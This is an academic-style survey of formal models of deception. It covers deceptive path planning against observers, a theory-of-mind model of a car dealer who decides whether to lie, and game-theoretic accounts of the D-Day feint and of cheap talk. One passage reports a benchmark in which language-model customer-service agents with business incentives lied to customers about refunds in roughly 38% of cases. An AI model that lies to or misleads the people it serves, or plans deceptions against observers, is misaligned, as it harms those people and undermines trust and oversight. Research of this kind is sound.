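However, Price and colleagues prefer a definition based on the agent's efficiency rather than the observer's beliefs. In their grid experiments, the lowest-cost plans contained no deceptive actions, yet one recognition program failed to rank the real goal first during 72% of those plans. In block stacking, one landmark method more than doubled the plan's cost and made 23% of its actions deceptive, but the other recognition program's failure rate rose only from 33% to 37%.

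It is clearer to name each strategy by its effect on the observer's beliefs. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) uses "goal obfuscation" for plans whose observable steps remain consistent with several goals. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes diversionary deception, meant to produce any false conclusion, from targeted deception, meant to produce a particular one. In these terms, the thief's ambiguous route is obfuscation and her decoy route is targeted deception.

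### What the false belief is for

For a thief, either kind of route is useful only if it changes what the guard does. Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021), in *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*, criticise planners that treat deception as the goal and measure success by how badly the observer predicts. Military deceptions such as the Trojan Horse served a larger objective. Benke and colleagues propose that an agent should work backwards from its objective, much as John did with the television:

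1. Imagine that the opponent is cooperative, and find what it could do that would let the agent succeed.
2. Find the beliefs that would lead the opponent to do this.
3. Look for uncertainties or biases through which the agent could create those beliefs.
4. Build the plan around them.

The thief needs the guard to leave the gallery unlocked, which he will do if he believes she is going to the alarm box. The camera shows him only where she walks. Benke and colleagues argue that an agent like the thief needs no separate rule for when to deceive, because it will choose an honest plan whenever that is the better way to achieve its objective. This works only if the agent accounts for the risks of deceiving when it compares plans. Their position paper includes no implementation to test.

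*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) applies part of this idea. The observer can block a route, and it picks the intervention it expects to hinder the agent most. The agent judges each belief the observer might hold by the intervention it would lead to.

Suppose the guard can lock either the gallery or the control room, and each lock adds ten steps to the route it blocks. If he assigns probability b to the painting being the thief's goal, he expects to add 10b steps by locking the gallery and 10(1 − b) by locking the control room, so he locks the gallery only if b is above 0.5. A detour that lowers b from 0.4 to 0.02 makes his belief much less accurate but does not help the thief, because he locks the control room either way.

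In one of Suttle and colleagues' grids, the exaggeration method of Savas and colleagues made detours towards goals that the observer could not protect. Suttle and colleagues' new methods generally led to lower journey costs when the observer intervened during a critical period, in which its beliefs depended heavily on the agent's position and the agent's costs depended heavily on the intervention. The results were mixed when the observer intervened outside that period.

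### Observers who expect deception

*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) distinguishes keyhole recognition, in which the agent does not know that anyone is trying to recognise its goal, from obstructed recognition, in which it knows and resists. Masters and Sardina model an agent that resists and an observer that reasons as if the agent did not know it was being watched. They call this observer naive and defend the assumption for first encounters. The assumption is still in use. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) extends deceptive planning to groups of agents, but its observer is passive and expects them to take optimal paths.

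Rostobaya and colleagues drop this assumption and treat the problem as a game between an agent with one of two goals and a defender who knows that the agent may deceive. At each step, the defender adds protection to one of the goals and cannot move that protection later. Suppose the museum guard adds one unit per step and thinks the painting is at least as likely a target as the box. The guard's strategy is then to add the unit to the painting whenever the thief gets closer to it than she has been before, and otherwise to add it to the box.

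If she goes straight to the painting, it receives eight units. If she makes a detour towards the box and turns back before reaching it, the guard protects the box during the detour, but she still has to make eight steps of new progress towards the painting. The painting again receives eight units, so the detour gains her nothing. A thief who wants the box can still benefit from ambiguity, because her first four steps also bring her closer to the painting. The box then receives only two units, instead of the six it would receive if the guard knew her goal.

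An observer who expects deception therefore removes its benefit for an agent with the likelier goal, but not always for an agent with the less likely one. Against this defender, ambiguous paths did better than exaggerated ones on randomly generated maps, although Savas and colleagues cite earlier work in which exaggeration deceived people more. In one worked example, a defender using the naive formula did almost as well as the strategic defender, placing an average of 11 units on the true goal compared with 11.4. On maps without obstacles, the two did equally well.

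An observer can also learn from experience to expect deception. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), models the observer as a neural network initially trained on honest paths. The network uses roughly the first half of each journey to predict which of five goals the agent will reach, and is then updated using the agent's actual goal. Over 400 journeys, an agent that kept using the same ambiguous strategy lost its initial advantage. Another agent adjusted its strategy after every journey, but each adjustment was a response to the observer as it was before its latest update.

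Cao and colleagues' own method also learns how the observer tends to change. It kept the true goal's probability lowest throughout, though its paths were slightly longer. After each journey, the agent receives the observer's exact probabilities for all five goals, information that few real deceivers would have. Even so, in tests with pirates who chased the agent to its predicted destination, the pirates caught it more often as the observer gained experience, whichever method the agent used.

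## Preconditions and the probability of success

Christian's deception planner assumes that the target will believe a suitable lie, and deceptive path planners predict only what an observer will infer from movements. A deceiver who answers questions also has to judge whether the target trusts it enough for a lie to work. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) presents a deceiver that makes this judgement before it speaks.

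In their example, a car dealer (a) wants a buyer (b) to conclude that he should buy a BMW that the dealer thinks is unsafe. The buyer doesn't know whether the car is safe, so he asks. Let p stand for "the BMW is safe" and r for "the buyer should buy the BMW". The dealer believes ¬p and ¬r. He also believes that the buyer accepts p → r, as in Sarkadi's earlier schema.

Sarkadi and colleagues define deception as the intention to make the target believe something the deceiver believes is false, in order to achieve an ulterior goal. Deception succeeds if the target reaches a conclusion the deceiver wanted it to reach and believes to be false. The definition mentions an ulterior goal, but the dealer's only desire in the model is B_b r, not the sale itself.

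### The preconditions

Sarkadi and colleagues give three preconditions for a deceptive interaction, whether it succeeds or fails:

- Known unknown: the target lacks some information and knows that it does.
- Unknown unknown: the target does not yet hold the belief that the deceiver wants it to reach.
- Theory of the target's mind: the deceiver has a model of what the target believes and how it reasons.

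They don't consider the known unknown a strong precondition, because deception can happen without it. If a buyer never thinks to ask whether a car is safe, the dealer can still say that it is, and the buyer may draw a false conclusion. The precondition mainly gives the buyer a reason to ask.

The unknown unknown is a strong precondition of the current model because it excludes any buyer who already believes r or ¬r. If he believes r, the dealer can't cause him to believe it. If he believes ¬r, he has to choose between his own belief and what the dealer's answer implies, and the dealer would have to predict that choice. Sarkadi and colleagues put such cases outside the scope of their paper. This is mostly a limit of the model, since people with prior beliefs can also be deceived. The model leaves out the parent who reassures a child who has begun to doubt Santa Claus, and any target who gives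 up a true belief for a false one.

Sarkadi and colleagues also call a theory of the target's mind a strong precondition. A dealer can't know what a buyer will infer from an answer without knowing what the buyer already believes and how he reasons. If the dealer picked an answer at random and the buyer happened to reach a false conclusion, they would not call it deception, because the dealer did not reason towards that result. The model of the target can be very small, though. Someone who tells a blunt lie may assume only that people generally believe what they hear.

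The two preconditions about the target can fail without the deceiver noticing. A dealer who wrongly thinks that the buyer has no opinion about the car can still attempt to deceive him. Sarkadi and colleagues also wrote the model as a program in Jason, a language for BDI agents. In the program, whether the dealer attempts a lie likewise depends on his own model of the buyer, which must include the information that the buyer believes neither p nor ¬p. A dealer who has no idea what the buyer thinks does not meet this condition.

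### Simulating the target

The dealer's reasoning combines two psychological accounts of how people understand one another. In "theory-theory", people store beliefs about what others believe. In "simulation theory", they put themselves in another person's place. The dealer starts with stored beliefs about the buyer, then imagines giving each possible answer and works out what the buyer would conclude. He relies on a trust rule, under which the buyer believes whatever the dealer tells him.

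1. The dealer imagines answering that the car is not safe. The buyer would then believe ¬p. Nothing in the dealer's model of the buyer leads from ¬p to r, and the dealer treats whatever he cannot derive as false, so he concludes that the buyer would not believe r.
2. He imagines answering that the car is safe. The buyer would believe p and, since he accepts p → r, would infer r.
3. This is the belief the dealer wants him to have, so the dealer considers giving this answer.
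4. He estimates the chance that it will work. If the chance is high enough for him, he says that the car is safe. Otherwise he says that it is not.

The deceptive answer is a lie here, but a deceptive answer can also be true. If the dealer thought the car was safe but far too expensive, the same steps would lead him to say truthfully that it is safe, much as John told Mary about his permanent job.

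A dealer who decides against lying has to tell the truth if there are only two possible answers. When there are more, the paper's general algorithm picks at random among the answers that would not produce the desired belief, and some of those could be false. The Jason program has stricter rules, under which a dealer who expects to fail says what he believes or says that he doesn't know.

The buyer decides whether to trust the answer and then draws his own conclusion from it. He does not simulate the dealer in return, which Sarkadi and colleagues leave to future work. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* later examined societies of agents with different levels of theory of mind.

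### Estimating the chance of success

The estimate uses three numbers between 0 and 1:

- α (trust) is how far the target trusts the information that the deceiver provides.
- β (communicative skill) is how well the deceiver can read the target's trust.
- γ (confidence) is how sure the deceiver is of its model of the target.

The deceiver multiplies α by β to estimate the target's trust, and multiplies the result by γ to estimate its chance of success, θ:

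θ = αβγ

Sarkadi and colleagues describe these quantities as conditional probabilities, but the calculation is a plain product. They do not propose a way to work out α, β or γ from evidence.

How high θ must be depends on the deceiver's profile. A reckless deceiver attempts deception if θ is at least 0.25. A cautious one, which would rather be honest than get caught, does so only if θ is at least 0.75. The model accounts for the risk of discovery only through these thresholds, since it includes no losses from being found out. Targets have profiles too. A credulous target believes an answer if α is at least 0.25, and a sceptical one only if α is at least 0.75. Below its threshold, a target believes the opposite of what it hears.

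Sarkadi and colleagues give an example with α = 0.4, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.8. The deceiver estimates the target's trust at 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and its own chance of success at 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.256. That chance is just high enough for a reckless deceiver but far too low for a cautious one. In the dealer's terms, the four possible pairings have these outcomes:

| Dealer | Buyer | Dealer says the car is | Buyer believes it is | Buyer thinks he should buy it |
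|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | Credulous | safe | safe | yes |
| Reckless | Sceptical | safe | not safe | no |
| Cautious | Credulous | not safe | not safe | no |
| Cautious | Sceptical | not safe | safe | yes |

The paper works through only the last row step by step. The dealer works out that a lie would give the buyer the belief the dealer wants, but he finds the chance of success too low and tells the truth. The buyer's trust of 0.4 is below the sceptic's threshold, so the buyer decides that the car must be safe and that he should buy it, as the dealer had originally wanted.

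In the paper's run of the car sale, α, β and γ are all 0.8, the dealer is reckless and the buyer is sceptical. The dealer calculates θ as 0.51 and lies, and the buyer trusts him just enough to believe the lie. A cautious dealer would tell the truth in this case, and also if all three values were 0.9, since θ would still be only 0.73. If the three values are equal, a cautious dealer starts lying when each reaches about 0.91.

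### The sixteen combinations

Sarkadi and colleagues tabulate every outcome. For each of the four pairings, α can be above or below the target's threshold, and θ can be above or below the deceiver's, which makes sixteen combinations. Each combination leads to one of four results.

| | Target believes the answer | Target believes the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver lies | Deception succeeds | Attempt fails |
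| Deceiver tells the truth | Target learns the truth | Unintended deception |

Sarkadi and colleagues consider "unintended deception" their most interesting result. They conclude that scepticism can harm a target and help a deceiver, who gets the benefit of deception without any of its drawbacks. They discuss unintended deception only for sceptical targets, but it also appears in their tables for credulous targets whose trust is below 0.25.

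It is doubtful that this outcome is deception. It fits their definition of success, because the buyer reaches a conclusion that the dealer believes is false and wants him to reach. But the dealer had decided not to deceive him. Sarkadi and colleagues require a theory of mind because they don't count a false belief as deception unless the deceiver reasoned towards it, and by that standard the buyer has misled himself.

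Pavel, who told Trofim the truth about going to Pinsk, is a different case because he expected Trofim to disbelieve him. The sceptical buyer reasons like Trofim, but the dealer can't plan like Pavel because in every simulation he assumes that the buyer will believe his answer. He accounts for distrust only afterwards, by lowering θ. According to the 2019 paper, exploiting a sceptic's distrust on purpose would take a deeper theory of mind than the model has.

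### Attempts that cannot fail

Three of the four combinations in which an attempt would fail are impossible. Sarkadi and colleagues note that this results from the influence of α on θ, but they don't discuss what it means for the estimate.

Since β and γ are at most 1, θ is never greater than α. A cautious deceiver lies only if θ is at least 0.75. Then α is also at least 0.75, so even a sceptic believes the lie and the attempt can't fail. A reckless deceiver can't fail against a credulous target either, because both have the same threshold of 0.25. Attempts fail only when a reckless deceiver lies to a sceptic whose trust is below 0.75.

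This makes θ a poor estimate of success. In the worked case θ is 0.256, but the lie is certain to work on a credulous target and to fail on a sceptical one. A deceiver that knew the target's profile and exact trust would not need an estimate.

The model also favours deceivers too much in what they know about the target. Their estimate of the target's trust starts from the true value and can be too low but never too high, and their model of the target is correct in all sixteen combinations. The buyer does accept that he should buy the car if it is safe, so a low γ represents doubt about something that never goes wrong. Outside the model, a dealer may fail because the buyer trusts him less than the dealer thinks, or because the buyer cares more about the price than about safety.

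### Skill and independence

The formula also handles communicative skill oddly. A deceiver with β = 0 can't read the target's trust at all, yet the formula makes it estimate that trust as zero rather than be uncertain about it. Low skill should make an estimate less reliable, and an unreliable estimate can be too high as well as too low.

One way to repair the formula is to let an unskilled deceiver fall back on α₀, the trust it would expect from people in general:

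estimated trust = βα + (1 − β)α₀

Suppose a dealer with β = 0.3 expects most people to trust him at 0.9 and meets a sceptical buyer whose actual trust is 0.6. He estimates the buyer's trust at 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.81. If he is sure of his model of the buyer (γ = 1), even a cautious dealer would lie, and the buyer would not believe him. Under the original formula, θ would be only 0.18, and even a reckless dealer would be honest. The repaired version allows for overconfident liars, whom the original rules out.

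Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the preconditions are independent. In another invented example, half of a dealer's customers are regulars. A regular has a 90% chance of believing him, and the dealer has a 90% chance of correctly predicting how a regular will reason. For strangers, both chances are 30%. Over all customers, each chance averages 60%, so multiplying the averages gives a 36% chance that a customer both believes him and reasons as he expects. If the two are independent within each group, the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.45. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because the customers who are more likely to believe him are also the ones whose reasoning he predicts better.

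### Distrust without disbelief

Unintended deception depends entirely on the rule that a distrustful target believes the opposite of what it hears. If the sceptical buyer ignored the dealer's answer, he would learn nothing about the car and not conclude that he should buy it. The model would then provide no evidence that scepticism is harmful.

With the rule in place, a sceptic whose trust is below 0.75 always ends up with the false belief after questioning a cautious deceiver, because such a deceiver always tells him the truth and he disbelieves it. An honest dealer would have the same effect on him, so the deceiver's wish to mislead him makes no difference.

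The rule is hard to defend at the thresholds that Sarkadi and colleagues chose. Suppose that α is the probability that an answer is true and that the buyer has no other evidence. A sceptic with α = 0.7 then thinks the answer is probably true but believes the opposite, and a credulous buyer with α = 0.3 thinks it is probably false but accepts it. Believing the opposite makes sense only if the speaker is more likely to be wrong or lying than to be telling the truth. It also requires a question with two possible answers. If a buyer asks which of five cars is the safest and distrusts the answer, there are four other cars and no single opposite to believe.

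People who distrust an answer can also check it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) represents distrust this way in a benchmark of language models. A customer-service agent knows that a customer is owed something, such as a refund, but has a business incentive to deny it. The customer, played by another program, can always look up the company's policy, and is more likely to do so the less it trusts the agent.

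The researchers compared levels of trust for the 11 models that lied often enough. When given an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so, these models lied in about 38% of cases, whatever the customer's initial trust. Their lies succeeded about 18% of the time when that trust was low and 58% when it was high, while the share that the customer detected fell from 72% to 32%. The researchers designed the customer to check less when it trusts more, so the rise in success was expected, and the figures are weak evidence about human customers. The steady rate of lying is more informative, because a deceiver that followed the 2019 model would lie less to a customer who distrusted it. These models either could not tell how much the customer trusted them, which would amount to a low β, or did not let it affect their decision.

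### Two theories of deceptive communication

Sarkadi and colleagues took the concepts of trust and communicative skill from interpersonal deception theory, which David Buller and Judee Burgoon proposed in 1996. The theory treats deception as a conversation in which each person watches the other and adjusts. A deceiver who notices suspicion changes what they say and how they say it, and the listener reacts in turn. Much of the earlier research had asked observers to spot liars who were not talking to them.

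The dealer's method for choosing an answer comes from information manipulation theory. Steven McCornack based the original 1992 version on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people expect each other to be informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. A deceptive message secretly violates at least one of these expectations. In 2014 McCornack and colleagues published a second version, which describes how people produce such messages. Speakers mostly tell the truth, leaving out or altering whatever would cause trouble, and they may decide to deceive only after they have begun to speak. Sarkadi and colleagues take from this version the idea that a speaker selects a few pieces of information from which the listener will infer the rest. But their dealer simulates every answer before speaking, so he does not much resemble the improvising speaker the theory describes.

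Some evidence suggests that deceivers can read trust, which β measures. In *Interpersonal Deception*, Burgoon, Buller and colleagues describe an experiment in which interviewees lied or told the truth to interviewers whom the researchers had made suspicious to varying degrees. Half of the pairs were friends and half were strangers. Participants perceived both suspicion and deceit when these were present. *Deceptively simple* reports a competitive game with cash prizes in which people who were better at deceiving were also better at detecting deception. This ability was unrelated to their IQ or self-rated emotional intelligence. The result fits a general skill at reading people, but it doesn't show that good deceivers succeed because they judge trust accurately.

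In interpersonal deception theory, communicative skill also includes appearing honest. In the 2019 model, skill affects only whether the deceiver lies. After a lie, the target's belief depends only on α, so a stammering dealer is as convincing as a smooth one if the buyer trusts them equally. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats skill as a quality of the message. Its 5,000 annotated statements were generated from 250 games of Avalon, in which two secret saboteurs try to avoid suspicion, and its list of tactics is based partly on both communication theories. An outright lie from a highly skilled saboteur is subtle and believable, while one from an unskilled saboteur is easy to refute.

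Research on familiarity also suggests that trust, skill and knowledge of the target are not independent. *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* (Burgoon, 2015) reviews experiments in which, over the course of a conversation, people deceiving friends got better than people deceiving strangers at managing what they said and how they came across. Friends have more facts to check a lie against, but a deceiver can fit the lie to what a friend knows and can more easily spot signs of disbelief. Burgoon thinks familiarity probably helps the deceiver more than the listener, since people seldom expect lies.

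The two theories disagree about how much mental effort deception takes. Interpersonal deception theory holds that strategic deception places an extra mental load on deceivers. As *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* summarises the theory, they must invent a plausible message, appear honest and watch the listener's reactions all at once. A deceiver under a heavy load is more likely to show signs of deception. According to the 2014 version of information manipulation theory, lying need not take more effort than telling the truth, and may take less when the truth is awkward.

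Much of the evidence fits either view. In a simulated insider attack, *Sorting Insiders From Co-Workers* found that insiders used fewer words than their honest colleagues and suggested that they were leaving out awkward information, as information manipulation theory predicts. But Burgoon lists short answers among the possible signs that a liar is thinking hard, and she also cites a study of company earnings calls in which statements related to fraud were longer and more detailed than others. Her review includes a meta-analysis of brain imaging in which eight of thirteen regions were consistently more active during deception, which favours the view that lying takes more effort. Burgoon accepts that some lies are easier than the truth, as telling a dying patient that there is hope may be. But she reads the 2014 theory as attributing every difference between truth and deception to memory and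 information processing, which she calls a serious overstatement.

Sarkadi and colleagues can combine the theories without settling this dispute because they leave mental load out of the model. They plan to add it later, and will then have to decide whether a lie or an awkward truth requires more effort from the dealer.

Neither theory is a secure foundation. *Investigative Interviewing Research* describes interpersonal deception theory as controversial, and Bella DePaulo and colleagues objected in 1996 that it has no central mechanism to explain what it describes. McCornack wrote in 1997 that his original account was not really a theory, so he later produced the second version. The experiments support the idea that trust and skill generally matter, but they don't test whether a deceiver's chance of success is the product of α, β and γ, and they don't provide values for them.

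Some of the same researchers have since begun to formalise a much longer list of influences. *Inside Deception* (Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop whose participants examined 21 factors that help people deceive other people, with the aim of enabling AI systems to detect attempted manipulation. The results concern two common techniques: repeating a falsehood through several channels, and using trust, ego, urgency or social proof to push someone into acting against their own interests. The 2019 model cannot represent most of these influences. If the dealer adds that another customer is coming for the BMW at noon, θ changes only if the remark changes how much the buyer trusts him.

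## Whether a strategic opponent can be deceived

In the 2019 model by Sarkadi and colleagues, which estimates a lie's chance of success, the buyer's trust in the dealer is just a number. But a buyer who knows that the dealer makes money by selling cars can work out how much trust the dealer deserves. He should expect the dealer to say the BMW is safe whether or not it is, so he should learn nothing from hearing it, and the dealer should gain nothing by lying. Yet some lies work even on opponents who know exactly what the liar wants.

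### The feint at Calais

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2003) starts from the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies could land at Calais or in Normandy. They placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais, then landed in Normandy. Crawford treats the fake army as a message, "we will attack Calais", that costs nothing to send. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk.

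In Crawford's game, the Allies choose where to attack and the Germans choose where to defend, without seeing each other's choice. The Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. Attacking an undefended Normandy is worth 1 to the Allies, and attacking an undefended Calais is worth a, which is greater than 1 because Calais was easier to attack. With a = 1.4, a value Crawford uses, the Allies' gains are as follows.

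| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 1.4 | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

Each side does worse if the other can predict its choice. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, both choose at random. If the Allies attack Calais with probability p, the Germans expect to lose 1.4p by defending Normandy and 1 − p by defending Calais. These losses are equal when p = 1/2.4, or about 0.42. By the same reasoning, the Germans defend Normandy with probability 0.42, and the Allies gain 1.4 × 0.42, or about 0.58, on average.

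Now suppose the Allies can send a message first. If the message gave the Germans any useful information about the attack, they would use it to reduce their losses. Their losses are the Allies' gains, so the Allies would do better to send messages unrelated to their plans. In every equilibrium, therefore, the Germans learn nothing from the message and ignore it, so they are not deceived and the Allies still gain 0.58.

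Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, asks why the Germans let an easily faked message from an enemy influence them. He also asks why the Allies, if they expected their feint at Calais to work, didn't instead feint at Normandy and attack Calais, the better prize.

In slides on the 2003 model, Crawford (2001) discusses an earlier explanation of feints by Hendricks and McAfee. In their game, the attacker divides a limited force between two sites, and the defender gets an unreliable signal of the division. The attacker sometimes places troops away from the real target to mislead the defender, and this sometimes works. But those troops are then missing from the real attack, whereas a fake army takes few resources away from it. The two sites are also interchangeable in the model, so it can't explain why the Allies feinted at Calais rather than Normandy.

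### Players who stop reasoning early

Crawford's own explanation is that some players, whom he calls Mortals, do not reason all the way to an equilibrium. Each Mortal follows a fixed rule that starts from taking messages literally and adds a few steps of outguessing.

| Level | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tells the truth | Believes the message |
| 1 | Lies, expecting the receiver to believe it | Assumes the opposite, expecting a lie |
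| 2 | Tells the truth, expecting the receiver to assume the opposite | Believes the message, expecting a double bluff |
| 3 | Lies, expecting the receiver to believe it | Assumes the opposite, expecting a lie |

Levels 1 and 3 behave identically, as do levels 0 and 2. Crawford therefore needs only two kinds of Mortal sender, Liars and Truth-tellers, and two kinds of Mortal receiver, Believers and Inverters. All Mortal senders attack Calais. A Liar says "Normandy", is sure that the Germans will believe it, and attacks Calais because victory there is worth more. A Truth-teller says "Calais" and attacks there.

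The remaining players are sophisticated. They know how common each type is and reason correctly about one another, but they can't tell which type they are facing.

Suppose the Allied commander comes from a population of 60% Liars, 20% Truth-tellers and 20% sophisticated players, and the German commander from one of 45% Believers, 15% Inverters and 40% sophisticated players. In equilibrium, sophisticated Allied commanders say "Calais" and attack Normandy.

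A sophisticated German who hears "Normandy" knows that the sender is a Liar, so he defends Calais. If he hears "Calais", the sender is equally likely to be a Truth-teller, who will attack Calais, or a sophisticated player, who will attack Normandy. He expects to lose 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 by defending Normandy and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 by defending Calais. He therefore defends Calais whatever he hears.

A sophisticated Allied commander has four options:

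| Message | Attack | Which Germans are at the wrong site | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calais | Normandy | Believers and sophisticated players | 0.85 |
| Normandy | Calais | Believers | 0.45 × 1.4 = 0.63 |
| Normandy | Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated players | 0.55 |
| Calais | Calais | Inverters | 0.15 × 1.4 = 0.21 |

The historical feint is the best option, gaining far more than 0.58, and this resolves both puzzles. Believers believe the message, and sophisticated Germans defend Calais because a mistake there would be worse for them. The Allies forgo the larger gain because only Believers would leave Calais undefended.

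Let r_B and r_I be the shares of Believers and Inverters among receivers, and let s_T and s_S be the shares of Truth-tellers and sophisticated players among senders. This equilibrium requires three conditions:

- r_B > r_I, so that it is better to fool Believers than Inverters.
- a r_B + r_I < 1. The feint at Calais beats everyone except Inverters and gains 1 − r_I, while the reverse feint gains a r_B.
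- s_S < a s_T, so that a sophisticated receiver who hears "Calais" still prefers to defend it.

If Believers are three times as common as Inverters, and Liars three times as common as Truth-tellers, the conditions hold as long as Believers make up less than 58% of receivers and sophisticated players less than 26% of senders. Crawford considers these ranges plausible. If there are more Believers than that, sophisticated senders prefer to say "Normandy" and attack Calais.

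If Inverters outnumber Believers, a sophisticated sender may do best to tell the truth. Crawford's 2019 example comes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. General Kongming lights campfires along the bad road where he is lying in wait. Cao Cao, who is fleeing, thinks the fires are a trick, so he takes that road and walks into the ambush. Kongming deceives him the same way Pavel deceived Trofim.

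### When randomising protects the credulous

These gains disappear when sophisticated players are common on both sides. Suppose 70% of senders are sophisticated, and the receivers are 30% Believers, 10% Inverters and 60% sophisticated. To leave the Allies nothing to exploit, 42% of Germans must defend Normandy after either message, the same share as in the game without messages.

After the message "Normandy", the Believers contribute 30 percentage points of the required probability that Normandy is defended, so about a fifth of the sophisticated players must also defend it. After "Calais", the Inverters contribute only 10 points, so slightly more than half of the sophisticated players must defend Normandy. When they randomise in these proportions, the Allies cannot gain more than 0.58 with any combination of message and attack. The sophisticated senders randomise in a similar way.

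This would not work in the earlier population, where 45% of Germans are Believers. After the message "Normandy", the Believers alone would put more than 42% of Germans in the wrong place, and sophisticated players could not compensate.

Randomising doesn't benefit every type. The table compares the average losses of German commanders in the two invented populations.

| German type | Feint equilibrium | Mixed equilibrium |
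|---|---|---|
| Believer | 1.04 | 0.58 |
| Inverter | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Sophisticated | 0.20 | 0.58 |

Believers are much safer among sophisticated players. Inverters and sophisticated players lose more in the mixed equilibrium because they face fewer Liars whose messages reveal the attack. Crawford suggests that sophisticated types would spread while they outperform Mortals and stop spreading once all types do equally well, so both could survive in the long run.

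Nobody measured the proportions of these types among German commanders, so the D-Day story illustrates the model but does not test it. Experiments provide better evidence. Crawford describes one by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and reports a number to a receiver, who then picks one. The receiver wants to match the true number, while the sender wants the receiver to pick a number b higher than the true one. When b is 2, the receiver ignores the report in every equilibrium.

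In the experiment, senders exaggerated, but their reports still tended to rise with the true number. Receivers allowed for some exaggeration, but not enough. A level-1 sender who sees a 2 when b is 1 reports 3, and a level-2 sender reports 4. Many participants' choices closely matched levels 1, 2 or 3. This fits Crawford's assumption that people start from the literal meaning of a message and then adjust.

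### Deceived without being wrong

In the feint equilibrium, the sophisticated German defends the wrong place, but he correctly believes that an attack on Normandy has a probability of one half. Because he has no false belief, he isn't deceived under the traditional definition.

In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning is false according to what the sender knows, regardless of the sender's intentions or whether the receiver believes it. Sobel calls a message deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver with more accurate beliefs.

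To make this precise, let μ(· | m) be the receiver's probabilities for the possible states of the world after message m. When the true state is θ, m is deceptive if there is another message n for which

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

where p is less than 1, n leaves θ some probability, and ρ is a distribution that gives θ none. In other words, the beliefs after m are those after n diluted with something entirely false.

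Suppose half of a dealer's cars are safe. He says "safe" about all of these and about half of the unsafe ones, and admits that the rest are unsafe. A buyer who knows this and hears "safe" gives the car a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3 of being safe, which is right on average. But if the car is unsafe, the buyer gives the truth a probability of only 1/3, when an honest answer would have raised it to 1. So the statement is deceptive by Sobel's definition, even though the buyer has made no mistake.

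Deception in this sense is therefore possible in equilibrium, and a receiver may be better off tolerating it. The buyer who listens to this dealer avoids some unsafe cars. If he ignored the dealer, the dealer could not deceive him, but he would also lose the information that helps him avoid those cars.

Lies don't always deceive. If every referee exaggerates a candidate's ability by one grade and every employer subtracts one grade, the employers still learn the truth. Sobel also separates deception from its consequences, and calls a message damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. A bluff is a deceptive message that the sender would not have chosen if the receiver had known the truth, such as a large bet on a poor hand in poker.

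By Sobel's definition, the feint at Calais deceives Believers, because the message "Normandy" would have led them to believe, correctly, that the commander meant to attack there. It does not deceive the sophisticated German, because "Normandy" would have left him further from the truth. He would have taken the sender for a Liar and been certain of an attack on Calais. This agrees with Crawford's conclusion that rational players exploit the others but are not fooled themselves.

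### Targets who think in averages

Ettinger and Jehiel (2010), in *A Theory of Deception*, model a different mistake. Their targets know how other people behave on average, but not how that behaviour varies from one situation to another. An earlier working paper, *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005), compares these targets to the young goats in a Grimm tale. The goats turn the wolf away and tell him that they know him by his rough voice and black feet. He disguises both, and the goats let him in because they still rely on signs that were useful only while he did not know they used them.

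The main example is the belief that liars avoid eye contact. Suppose half of all people are manipulative. Manipulative people slightly dislike looking others in the eye, and everyone else slightly enjoys it. In 80% of encounters nothing is at stake, so only those who enjoy eye contact make it. In the remaining 20%, the listener will do the speaker a favour if she is at least 75% sure that the speaker is not manipulative. In these encounters, manipulative people make eye contact too.

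The target has learned, correctly, that people who aren't manipulative always make eye contact and that manipulative people do so 20% of the time. When someone looks her in the eye, she applies Bayes' rule and concludes that this person is trustworthy with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.83

and does the favour. But she is in an encounter with something at stake, where everyone makes eye contact, so the correct probability is still 0.5. Her statistics are accurate, but she has applied them to a situation they don't describe.

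The trick works only if manipulative people don't need it too often. If more than a third of encounters had something at stake, the target's estimate would fall below 75% and eye contact would no longer win the favour.

Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, gives the general definition. Each player sorts the situations in which others act into analogy classes and knows only the average behaviour in each class. For a class α, this average is

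β(α) = Σ P(c) σ(c) / Σ P(c)

where the sums run over the situations c in the class, P(c) is the probability that situation c arises, and σ(c) is the actual behaviour in it. The player expects β(α) in every situation in the class and chooses the best response. Common situations have the most weight, so the player's expectations are least accurate for unusual ones. Ettinger and Jehiel connect this to a well-known bias in social psychology, the fundamental attribution error, in which people underestimate how far behaviour depends on the situation.

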